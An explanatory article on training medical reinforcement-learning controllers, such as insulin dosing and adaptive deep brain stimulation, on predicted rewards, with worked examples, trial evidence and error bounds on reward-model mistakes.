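# Training controllers on predicted rewards in medicine and other safety-critical settings

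## What it means to train a controller on predicted rewards

Reinforcement learning builds a controller, a program that makes one decision after another, by letting it act and scoring the results with rewards. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards actions that bring more reward, so designers don't have to specify the right action for every situation. This is easiest when rewards are immediate and free to measure, as in a video game. With a patient or a fusion machine, the result that matters may take years to appear, be expensive to measure, or involve real damage. Designers therefore train a model to predict the reward and let the controller learn, partly or wholly, from the predictions. Rewards that a model estimates are called predicted (or synthetic) rewards, while those computed from measurements taken after the action are called observed rewards.

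Insulin dosing involves all of these parts. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it themselves or wear a pump. Too much insulin can make glucose dangerously low within hours, while too little leaves it high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 25 adults with the disease to build a learning system that recommends injections and snacks, and tests it only in simulation.

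### The parts of a learning controller

The *state* is the information the controller uses to make a decision. In GUIDE, it covers the past six hours in five-minute steps: sensor glucose, carbohydrates eaten, insulin injected, the time since the last meal and the last injection, the hour of day, and whether the person is asleep. Once an hour, the controller picks an *action*: do nothing, or, at a chosen moment in the coming hour, eat 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate or inject 2 to 15 units of insulin. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In GUIDE, it is a neural network.

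The *reward* comes mostly from a formula that scores glucose values. A value between 70 and 180 mg/dL scores between 0 points, at either end of the range, and 100 points, at 125. Each mg/dL below 70 subtracts 7 points, and each one above 180 subtracts 2. The reward adds up the scores for twelve glucose values an hour, and it includes other terms that discourage actions such as eating again too soon after a meal.

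A controller that chased only the next hour's reward would dose badly, since insulin goes on working for hours. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

GUIDE uses a discount factor of γ = 0.98, so the last hour of a simulated day counts about 63% as much as the first. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the discount factor keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end and favours rewards that come sooner. At γ = 0, only the coming hour would count, so a dose that fixed glucose at bedtime would score well even if it caused a severe low at three in the morning.

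The *value function* is the average return expected from a given state under a given policy. The Q function is the average return expected after taking a particular action in that state and following the policy from then on. These values have to be estimated, so many systems train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates long-term value. The survey *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the error in the critic's estimates as the feedback that improves the actor.

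Suppose the critic predicts that a four-unit injection will earn 8,000 points over the rest of the day. The next hour earns 600 points, and the critic then predicts 7,000 more. A better-informed estimate is 600 + 0.98 × 7,000 = 7,460. The original estimate was 540 points too high, so a training step lowers it slightly. Other training steps adjust the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest. After thousands of corrections, the critic's estimates reflect consequences many hours away, even though each correction used only one hour's reward.

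In this arrangement, rewards affect the policy only through the critic. If the reward of 600 was a prediction and a measurement would have given 300, the critic's target is 300 points too high. Once the critic has learned that target, its target for the hour before is 294 points too high, and the error spreads to earlier hours in the same way. The critic's update is the same whether the extra reward is a prediction error or a real benefit of the injection.

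### Why the real outcome is missing

A person with diabetes wants a controller to help them live a long life with few dangerous glucose lows and no damage to their eyes, kidneys or nerves. Most of these outcomes take years to show, but the controller needs a reward value within the hour. Even glucose lags. Khamesian and colleagues note that it typically starts to respond 15 to 30 minutes after a meal and keeps changing for much longer.

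Delay is one of several obstacles. In a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) observes that healthcare rewards are rarely a single, timely signal that everyone accepts. Death matters enormously but is a sparse signal, recorded once, at the end of a long series of decisions. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) call reward design the fundamental bottleneck of clinical reinforcement learning.

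In other settings, the main problem is the time and money that measurement takes. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery, where software can propose billions of molecules but testing one takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. Some measurements are too invasive to repeat often; patients won't have blood drawn from a vein every five minutes. Others would require harming the patient, since an insulin controller would have to cause a severe low to learn from experience how bad it is. Zhao says most healthcare systems learn *offline*, from existing records, because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Those records can also have gaps. An entry may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it, and some of the food logs used for GUIDE were incomplete.

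### Three links between the outcome and the prediction

A predicted reward stands at the end of a chain, and each link can break while the others hold.

The first step is to choose a *proxy*, a quantity that replaces the true reward because it is easier to measure or predict. For insulin the usual proxy is glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and using it takes judgement about how to weigh lows against highs. GUIDE's formula gives a glucose value of 60 a penalty of 70 points, the same as a value of 215. A doctor might reasonably want a different weighting, and a patient who lives alone and fears a low at night might want another. Other proxies have plainer flaws. Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and that a reward for taking medication as prescribed doesn't measure whether the medication helps.

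Errors can also enter when the proxy is measured. A glucose sensor reads the fluid under the skin, not the blood, and its readings can be late or wrong. Khamesian and colleagues acknowledge that their controller has access only to sensor signals, meal entries and insulin doses, not to the patient's true physiological state.

The last link is the model's prediction of the measurement. In GUIDE, a network trained separately for each patient predicts the next twelve sensor readings from the recent record, and the reward formula uses those predictions.

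A good score on the last link proves less than it may seem to. Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with sensor readings that were not used in training. A model could pass that test perfectly and still reproduce every fault of the sensor, because it learned to predict the sensor's readings. The test also doesn't show whether 60 and 215 are equally bad.

### Three ways of using predicted rewards

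One method is to add the predicted reward to the measured reward. Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) do this with their SEA-DBS controller in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*. Every update of the critic still includes a measured reward, so measurements must continue throughout training.

Predicted rewards can also fill in a fixed data set. A hospital or robotics laboratory may have many recorded states and actions but rewards for only a few. Designers train a reward model on the scored part, use it to score the rest, and then train a policy offline on the completed set, without measuring any more rewards. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) applied this to robotic manipulation and found that policy learning could be quite robust to flaws in the reward model. In *How to Leverage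 Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu, Kumar and colleagues used no reward model. They gave every unscored step a reward of zero and often still got good policies.

If training with zeros in place of the missing rewards can produce a good policy, then a good policy is weak evidence that predicted rewards were accurate. Chaudhari and colleagues, who also fill the gaps with zero or with the lowest possible reward, found that the outcome depends heavily on which steps have a real reward. The most important were those along the best course of action and at the points where a policy could recover after straying from it.

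The remaining method is to generate rewards step by step inside a *learned simulator*. The simulator combines a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, with a reward function that is either learned or fixed by formula. The policy acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, and the policy acts again from the new state. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems of this kind, including models of tumours, kidney injury and surgical scenes. GUIDE also uses a learned simulator. Each simulated day starts from six hours of real records, and each step replaces one of those hours with a predicted one. For the last 18 of the day's 24 decisions, all the glucose values in the state are the model's own predictions, so errors can accumulate.

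Designers can train a policy inside such a simulator without new measurements, although they can choose to include some. MedDreamer, a treatment-recommendation system that Liu and colleagues describe, trains its policy on a mixture of real and imagined patient histories.

A simulator can be written by hand instead of learned from data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients with individual settings for traits such as insulin sensitivity and stomach emptying. The paper's reward follows a published risk formula for blood glucose, with a penalty of 10,000 points if glucose drops below 10 mg/dL or rises above 600 mg/dL. The people who wrote the physiology and the scoring may have got either wrong, but the reward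 does not depend on a network's prediction about a particular patient.

### Wrong dynamics, wrong reward, wrong goal

When a policy trained on predictions turns out badly, the fault can lie in quite different places, and the remedies have little in common.

A dynamics error is a wrong forecast of what happens next. For example, the model might predict a glucose of 110 after a dose that would actually lower the patient's glucose to 60. GUIDE's formula correctly gives 110 a score of about 73 points, but the patient's real glucose would have received a 70-point penalty. Because the glucose part of GUIDE's reward is a fixed formula, errors in predicting it can only come from the dynamics.

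A reward-model error occurs when events are predicted correctly but assigned the wrong reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, isolated this error with a simulated robot that waters plants on a grid. The robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet plant, but it received these rewards only in the left half of the room. A reward model trained on the left half predicted rewards for the right half, and the robot tended the plants about equally well on both sides. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a one-point penalty that the robot never observed. Although the cacti looked different from the other plants in the robot's input, it watered them at a similar rate. The error was in the predicted reward, since the grid's behavior had not changed and the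 true reward included the penalty.

Some systems can have both errors at once. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, train one set of networks to predict a patient's next state and a separate network to predict the immediate outcome of a treatment. They then test their policies in an environment simulated by these networks. A policy could score well there because it chooses good treatments, because the predicted states are too optimistic, or because the predicted outcomes are too favorable.

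A badly chosen goal can do harm even when every prediction is perfect. More data will usually improve a dynamics model or a reward model, but it won't change how the reward weighs lows against highs. Zhao proposes testing the goal by slightly altering the definition of the reward and training again. If the resulting policy is qualitatively different, the study has found a problem in its specification rather than a best treatment. He also warns against expressing absolute clinical limits only as large penalties, because enough small gains can outweigh any finite penalty.

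### The case for predicted rewards

The argument for training controllers on predicted rewards is strong, partly because the alternative is to experiment on patients. To evaluate five learning algorithms, Khamesian and colleagues ran each one for 50 simulated days on each of 25 patients, a total of 6,250 patient-days, not counting training. They also ran a policy that chose actions at random, which nobody could try on a person. Simulated glucose was below 70 for 5.9% of the time under this policy, compared with roughly 0.5% under the best algorithms. They cite safety, ethics, cost and time as reasons for working in simulation, and regard the work as groundwork for clinical trials.

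Training on predicted rewards also requires less data. Murphy's overview notes that methods without a model may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious problem when interactions are hard to obtain. A reward model can also use what it has learned to predict rewards where no one measures them, as the watering robot's did before the cacti arrived. In medicine, patients tire of tests and can supply only limited hours of data, so a controller may be unable to learn without a reward model.

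Liu and colleagues accept both advantages and add that a wrong simulator can amplify bias. GUIDE's results suggest that this would be hard to detect from simulated results alone. Its best policy kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time in the learned simulator, against 77.4% in the patients' real histories, though Khamesian and colleagues offer the comparison only as context because the conditions differed. But the random policy also produced steadier glucose than in the patients' real histories, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 20.7% against 29.1%. Random injections and snacks should not make glucose steadier. The simulated days had their own meal schedule, which may explain some of the gap, but the rest is probably because the simulator smooths out swings that occur in real patients. This smoothing could also explain some of the eight-point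 gain in time in range, and determining how much would require glucose measurements from people following the policy.

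## A brain-stimulation controller trained partly on its own reward predictions

Ravivarapu and colleagues trained their SEA-DBS controller on measured rewards with predicted rewards added to them. This seems the most cautious way to use predictions, because real measurements continue throughout training. Their equations are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what the predictions contribute. The measured part of the reward comes from a single brain signal, and other researchers have studied in patients how well that signal reflects symptoms.

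### A simulated patient and one brain signal

Parkinson's disease destroys the brain cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain regions that help control movement. People with the disease become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor. Drugs such as levodopa make up for some of the lost dopamine, but their benefit tends to shrink over the years and they can cause involuntary movements (dyskinesias). Some patients then have surgery for deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send short electrical pulses into the basal ganglia. Conventional devices stimulate constantly at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. Adaptive devices adjust the stimulation in response to signals they record from the brain.

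The usual signal is beta power, the strength of brain rhythms between roughly 13 and 35 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). These rhythms are unusually strong in untreated Parkinson's disease. Medication and effective stimulation weaken them, and movement improves at the same time.

SEA-DBS learned to lower beta power in a computer model of the cortex, thalamus and basal ganglia, with ten neurons standing for each population of cells. Every 2 milliseconds the controller either delivers a pulse to the subthalamic nucleus, a common target of the surgery, or does nothing. Its state is a window of recent beta power values, calculated from the firing of model neurons in a neighbouring region. The reward depends on the average of that window, P:

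reward = (10 × (P − 0.35))² if P is below 0.35

reward = −(10 × (P − 0.35))² otherwise

An average of 0.30 therefore earns 0.25 points, and an average of 0.40 loses 0.25. The curve is flat near the threshold and gets steeper further away. Lowering beta from 0.35 to 0.34 adds 0.01 points, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.29 adds 0.11, so the controller gains more from suppressing beta that is already low. The formula doesn't set a healthy level of beta below which further suppression stops earning points.

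The printed reward formula also has no penalty for stimulating. Ravivarapu and colleagues write that the reward penalises overstimulation and promotes energy efficiency, but the formula contains only beta power. A policy that stimulated at every opportunity would earn the same reward as one that stimulated less, provided beta power stayed equally low.

### The training loop

SEA-DBS uses an actor and a critic, plus a third network, the reward model. All three start with random settings and learn together. Each step of training runs as follows:

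1. The actor takes the current state and scores the two options, pulse and no pulse.
2. The program adds random noise to the scores and picks an option. The method, called Gumbel-Softmax, keeps the choice random but still lets training trace how the actor's settings affected it. A temperature setting falls over time, to shift the controller from exploring towards using what it has learned.
3. The simulated brain responds, and the program computes the next state and the observed reward.
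4. The reward model predicts the reward from the state and the action.
5. The program stores the step in memory, with both the observed and the predicted reward.
6. It draws 32 stored steps at random and updates the networks. The critic moves towards its target, the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the reward model towards a smaller squared difference between predicted and observed rewards.

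The memory can hold 8,192 steps, but the training run has only 4,500, so no step is overwritten. If the critic is trained on the stored predictions, as the printed procedure implies, predictions made when the reward model was almost untrained can still influence the critic at the end of the run.

### What the critic's target does

Ravivarapu and colleagues add the predicted reward to the critic's usual target:

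target = observed reward + predicted reward + γ × (value of next state)

The following analysis is based on this equation, not on the paper's experiments. If the observed reward is r and the prediction is off by e, then the predicted reward is r + e, and the two rewards add up to 2r + e, which equals 2 × (r + e/2).

If the prediction is perfect, the error e is zero and the critic trains on doubled rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best action in each state stays the same. A perfect reward model therefore gives the critic no new information. If the prediction is wrong, the critic trains on twice the sum of the observed reward and half the error.

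Suppose a pulse would earn 0.25 points and no pulse 0.16. If the reward model is right about the pulse but predicts 0.40 for no pulse, which is 0.24 too high, the sums of observed and predicted reward are 0.50 and 0.56, and the worse action looks better for that step. An error of 0.10 would not have changed the order, because half of it is less than the 0.09-point difference between the actions. Including the observed reward thus gives some protection, whereas a controller trained on predictions alone would be exposed to the whole error. An equal error for every action would do no harm, since all episodes have the same length.

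The reward model is supposed to reduce reliance on real-time feedback. Every update still needs a measured reward, so the model can reduce this reliance only if the controller learns in fewer steps. Doubled rewards might speed up learning by themselves, because they put the targets further from the critic's initial guesses, which can make each correction larger, as a higher learning rate would. The size of this effect depends on the software that applies the corrections.

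The predictions could also help by reducing noise in the rewards. Some connections in the simulated brain are random, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. A model fitted by squared error tends towards the average of those rewards, and mixing a noisy reward half and half with its true average halves the noise. Training the ordinary controller with every observed reward doubled would help distinguish this benefit from the effect of larger rewards. If that controller learned as fast as SEA-DBS, the predictions would have helped only by increasing the scale of the rewards. Ravivarapu and colleagues do not report such a run.

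### What the experiments found

The controller trained for 150 episodes of 30 steps. Each episode covered 60 milliseconds of simulated brain activity, for a total of nine seconds. One cycle of a 13 Hz rhythm takes 77 milliseconds, which is longer than an episode. The training was far too short to capture effects of stimulation that build up over minutes or hours, which matter a great deal to patients.

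The baseline was an ordinary actor-critic controller without the reward model or the Gumbel-Softmax choice. Ravivarapu and colleagues changed the random seed of the simulated brain every 10, 20, 50 or 75 steps to imitate disease that progresses at different speeds.

| Steps between changes | Beta power, baseline | Beta power, SEA-DBS | Reward, baseline | Reward, SEA-DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 364 | 326 | −0.020 | 0.058 |
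| 20 | 366 | 309 | −0.026 | 0.168 |
| 50 | 332 | 304 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| 75 | 328 | 302 | 0.048 | 0.230 |

Beta power was 8% to 16% lower under SEA-DBS. The larger differences in reward aren't separate evidence, because dividing each beta figure by 1,000 and putting it into the reward formula reproduces all eight rewards to within rounding. The figures are also single averages, reported without any spread across repeated training runs, so it's hard to judge how much of the gap is due to chance.

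The table can't isolate the reward model's effect, because SEA-DBS differs from the baseline in two ways. An ablation comes closer by adding each component separately. Over ten stimulation steps, the reward model alone brought some improvement. Ravivarapu and colleagues attribute its weak early performance to noisy predictions and the small training set of 4,500 samples. Gumbel-Softmax alone brought limited gains, and the two together produced the largest and steadiest drop in beta. This is decent evidence that the combination works in the simulator, though doubled rewards may have affected both versions that include the reward model.

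The paper does not report the reward model's error on data it had not trained on. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how large e was, whether it differed between pulsing and not pulsing, or when in training the predictions became good enough to use. The remark about noisy predictions suggests that e was not negligible early in training.

SEA-DBS has not been tested on patients either, and its developers leave tests on physical systems to future work. Some features of the simulation would not carry over easily. The developers compared stimulation at 30 and 50 Hz and found 50 Hz better at lowering beta, but clinical devices typically use 130 to 185 Hz, according to *Neurophysiologically Realistic Environment for Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and colleagues, 2025). In patients with gait problems, 60 Hz stimulation helped walking but did not improve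 slowness, tremor or the overall motor score, according to the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. Kuzmina and colleagues also built a simulator with 15 features that earlier ones had left out, including noise, gradual drift in the signal and changes at the electrode. A controller that does well without these features may do worse when they are present.

### Does beta power stand for symptoms?

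Even with an error-free reward model, SEA-DBS would only have learned to lower beta power. Whether that helps a patient depends on how closely beta power follows symptoms, which varies with the comparison being made.

Across patients, the link between beta power and symptoms is weak. *Beyond beta rhythms*, an analysis of 119 patients from five data sets, found a correlation of 0.24 between low-beta power and the severity of motor symptoms, so low-beta power accounts for about 6% of the variation in severity between patients. Combining it with two other features of the same recordings raised the correlation to 0.47. The analysis also found that stable results need more than 100 patients, which helps to explain why smaller studies disagreed. *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms in 106 Parkinson's patients* reports a similar correlation of 0.21 when patients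 were off their medication and no significant correlation when they were on it. The drop in beta after medication correlated somewhat better with the improvement in symptoms, at 0.36.

However, a controller has to detect whether a patient is worse now than ten minutes ago, not compare patients with each other. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) defends beta on the grounds that correlations across a group do not directly reflect the changes within one person that adaptive stimulation uses.

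*Suppression and Rebound of Pallidal Beta Power* describes a patient whose beta and slowness of movement had a correlation of 0.84 as doctors varied the stimulation strength. Above 4 milliamps, both the slowness and beta increased, so a reward for low beta would have steered a controller away from overstimulating. But a second pair of recording contacts in the same patient showed no significant relationship, and the patient's stiffness stayed the same at every strength while beta changed.

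Beta also misses some symptoms and reacts to things that aren't symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that it does not track tremor, and that heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the recording. In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 patients without medication or stimulation as they went from sitting to standing to walking. Power in the upper part of the beta band fell at each stage, while the lower part showed no consistent pattern. The changes persisted under treatment but were smaller.

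A reward based on beta could therefore rise because the patient stood up, and training would attribute the increase to any pulse the controller happened to deliver at that moment. With enough data such coincidences should average out, unless the controller's pulses tend to coincide with movement. The brain simulation used to train SEA-DBS does not include standing up, so training could not reveal this problem.

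### Adaptive stimulation in people

Adaptive stimulation already works in patients, but most of the human evidence comes from controllers that follow fixed rules set by clinicians. Parkinson's disease is the only condition for which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and current systems use beta power to adjust stimulation, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. Early tests were short and small. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation improved motor symptoms by about 34% and used about 55% less energy than continuous stimulation.

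The largest test so far is ADAPT-PD, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. It enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe already stable on continuous stimulation. The device's single-threshold mode reacts quickly when beta crosses a set level, while its dual-threshold mode adjusts stimulation over minutes to keep beta between two limits. People who tolerated both modes spent 30 days on each, in random order, without knowing which was active.

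The main outcome was the number of hours a day with symptoms under control and no troublesome dyskinesias, which participants recorded in diaries. A participant counted as a success if they lost less than two of those hours a day on adaptive stimulation compared with continuous stimulation. In the dual-threshold mode 91% succeeded, and in the single-threshold mode 79% did, both well above the goal of 50%. But the researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact, and it tests only whether adaptive stimulation is not much worse than continuous stimulation.

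Koeglsperger and colleagues report more mixed results for individuals. The dual-threshold mode gave 22 people more good hours than continuous stimulation did, and 13 people fewer. The single-threshold mode was better for 13 and worse for 16. About a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. Participants also knew when they were on continuous stimulation, so their expectations may have affected their diary entries. The energy saving was modest, at 11% to 13%, and sensing the brain signal can raise power use by up to about 15%.

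A smaller trial with stronger blinding found a different signal. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, gave four men both kinds of stimulation in a blinded, randomised crossover. They searched each man's recordings for the best marker of how well his medication was working. In all four it was a gamma rhythm, which is faster than beta and locks on to the stimulation pulses. The device reduced stimulation while the drugs were active and increased it as they wore off. Motor symptoms and quality of life improved compared with carefully tuned continuous stimulation, and Oehrn told Live Science (*Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial*) that the device halved the duration of motor symptoms. Four patients are too few to establish how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

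Researchers also ran into practical limits when they used beta at home. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients through two weeks each of continuous and beta-driven stimulation. The group's well-being improved, and six of the eight chose to stay on the adaptive setting. But the patients knew which setting they had, and in some cases artefacts in the recording caused the device to adapt wrongly.

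In June 2026, two studies addressed walking problems, which continuous stimulation often treats poorly. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) tested stimulation timed to each swing of the leg. The team searched all frequencies from 2.5 to 50 Hz at every recording site for the best marker of a swing, which differed between patients and even between the two halves of one patient's brain. Three of the five patients then tried the method at home for 8 to 10 days per setting under double-blind conditions, and had fewer falls than on continuous stimulation. Scafa and colleagues trained a program to recognise what the patient was doing from changes in brain rhythms during movement, then switched to settings suited to that activity. This improved walking without losing control of other symptoms.

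These trials support using beta to decide when to stimulate, within limits set by a clinician. SEA-DBS makes lowering beta the goal, which requires beta to track the patient's condition much more closely. The dual-threshold mode in ADAPT-PD adjusts stimulation to keep beta in a range, so a misleading reading can move the stimulation only between preset bounds. A learning controller rewarded for ever lower beta will search for any pulse pattern that lowers it, including patterns that don't help the patient.

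### When patients' scores and the computed reward disagree

Researchers at Duke University have compared a computed reward with patients' own results. Gao, Feng and colleagues tried learned stimulation controllers in four patients (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023). Gao, Gao and colleagues later tested six policies in each of the same four patients, running each policy for more than 100 minutes in total (*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, 2023).

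Every two seconds the program computed a reward. It subtracted 1 point if beta was above a threshold set for that patient. It also subtracted up to 0.2 points in proportion to the strength of stimulation, a penalty that the SEA-DBS formula lacks. At the end of each session the patient received a human score. Half of it was the patient's own rating from 1 to 10, a quarter was how fast the patient opened and closed the hand, and a quarter depended on how much of the session the patient had tremor.

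Within each patient, computed rewards and human scores were negatively correlated across the six policies. The published scores suggest this is because, in all four patients, the policy with the second-best computed reward had the worst human score, usually by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the negative correlation to the computed rewards being penalties, while the human scores are positive numbers. That can't be the reason, since adding 1,000 points to every reward would make them all positive and leave the correlation unchanged.

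| Patient | Correlation, all six policies | Human score of the policy ranked second by computed reward | Human scores of the other five | Correlation without that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 105 | 158 to 187 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −0.48 | 186 | 229 to 240 | −0.53 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 69 | 159 to 166 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 66 | 130 to 155 | 0.77 |

The last column, calculated here from the published scores, gives the correlation with one policy left out. Without that policy, the correlation turns positive in three of the four patients. With so few policies, none of these correlations is precise, and they do not establish that lower beta generally makes patients feel worse. The policy with the best computed reward did reasonably well on the human score, ranking between first and fourth. But the computed reward did not identify the one policy that clearly served each patient badly.

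The penalty for stimulation is unlikely to explain this by itself. If the published rewards are plain sums over a session of 300 steps, using the weakest allowed stimulation would reduce the penalty by at most 36 points in patient 0 and 24 in the others. These policies earned 43 to 62 points more than the policy with the next-lower reward. On that assumption, beta must have been below the threshold more often under the policy with the worst human score. One of the six policies was a constant minimum dose, which the researchers included as an example of poor control. It may be the one with the worst human score, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

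The same paper compared rewards with outcomes in a much larger group, 1,288 university students who used a tutoring program. The program earned a point whenever a student's answer was at least 80% correct. The correlation between those points and the students' improvement from one exam to the next was between 0.03 and 0.18 in each of five academic years.

To address this, the researchers estimated the human score directly, before trying a new policy on a patient. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under old policies to predict how a new one would perform. One common method gives more weight to recorded sessions in which the old policy acted as the new one would. A score given only at the end of a session makes this difficult, because it doesn't show which of 300 or more actions affected it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* therefore trains a network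 to divide the score among the steps. The parts must add up to the full score, and similar situations should receive similar parts. Standard evaluation methods can then use these reconstructed rewards.

These step-by-step rewards are predictions, but the researchers could check the resulting estimates against sessions with real patients. Across four evaluation methods and four patients, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual order of the six policies ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlation was usually higher than with the simpler approach of assigning the whole score to the last step. For patient 3, with the weighting method, using step-by-step rewards raised it from 0.16 to 0.71. The researchers used these estimates only to evaluate policies and left training policies on the estimates for later work.

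## What mathematics says about policies trained on wrong rewards

The Duke researchers could check their step-by-step rewards against scores from real patients. Where nobody can collect such scores, a designer who can assume something about the errors in the rewards can still prove a limit on the harm they do. If every prediction is close to the truth, the possible loss is small and easy to calculate. If the predictions are only close on average, or only correlated with the truth, a policy can end up worse than the behaviour it replaced even as its predicted score rises.

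### When every prediction is close

Suppose the predicted reward differs from the true reward by at most ε in every state and for every action, and the dynamics are exactly right. Run one policy and add up its rewards both ways. The two totals can drift apart by ε in the first step, by γε in the next (after discounting), then by γ²ε, and so on:

error in value ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the error is at most 1% of the range. The bound depends on the discount factor as much as on the reward model's error. With the same ε, it is 0.5 at GUIDE's γ of 0.98 and 10 at a γ of 0.999.

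Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted value, so the loss from choosing the wrong policy can be twice the prediction error. Suppose predicted values are off by at most 1. If the best policy is worth 50 but its predicted value is 49, a policy worth 48 could also have a predicted value of 49. Training may then keep the worse policy, for a loss of 2. The loss can't be larger, because a policy worth less than 48 would have a predicted value below 49. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that, in general, the chosen policy loses at most twice the maximum error in predicted value.

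If the best option's true reward exceeds every other option's by more than twice the prediction error, the model must rank it first, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows for programs that choose among candidate actions. Small errors can therefore only mix up options that are nearly equal.

### When the dynamics are wrong too

In a learned simulator the states are predictions as well. A standard result called the simulation lemma covers both kinds of error. For rewards between 0 and 1, it reads:

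error in value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here δ is the dynamics error. For each state, the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state are summed, and δ is the largest of these sums. If δ is 0.01, the model puts up to 0.5% of the probability on the wrong next states, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.

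The ε term is the earlier bound. The δ term is divided by (1 − γ)² because a wrong next state can occur at any step and can affect every later reward. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the δ term is 49.5, about half the maximum possible value, while a reward error of ε = 0.01 contributes only 1.

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma exaggerates. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step for ever, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead follow the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. The overlap loses at most 0.5% of itself per step, so it shrinks towards zero and never passes it. This leads to a sharper bound:

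error in value ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ/2))

With both errors at 0.01, the sharper bound is 33.8, compared with 50.5 from the original lemma. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In their example, the real system stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model predicts a slightly smaller reward and a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives none.

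These formulas explain why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls reward error "not severe" next to dynamics error and leaves it out of later results. That is reasonable when both errors are equally small everywhere. It is also reasonable for GUIDE, which scores glucose with a fixed formula. But a reward model trained on a few hundred scored examples may be wrong by a whole point in some states. With ε = 1, the reward part of the bound is 100, which is too large to rule anything out.

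Predicting the final result of each option directly, without simulating the steps, avoids the dynamics term. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares the two approaches for tasks with a single score at the end. Simulating H steps and then scoring the result gives an error of up to H times the error per step, plus the scoring error. A direct prediction has only its own error, but that error must be small for every available option.

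### Why a low average error is not enough

In all these bounds, ε is the largest error anywhere, including in states that nobody has recorded, so developers can't measure it. They usually report the average error over recorded states that they kept out of training, which can be small even when the largest error is huge.

Suppose a reward model is perfect in 99.9% of the logged states and 1 unit too high in the remaining 0.1%. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, which would look excellent in a results table. If a policy learns to move into the misjudged states and stay there, it earns 1 unit less per step than the model predicts, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted shortfall adds up to 100 units. Using the average absolute error of 0.001 as ε in the formula would have suggested a shortfall of at most 0.1.

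Developers may not detect the problem from the logs. If they test the model on 1,000 independently drawn states, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none comes from the bad region, in which case the measured error is exactly zero.

A trained policy is also more likely than a random one to reach these states. Training pushes it towards states where the model predicts too much reward. Average error does not distinguish these overestimates from underestimates, which only make the policy avoid some states and miss whatever reward they offered.

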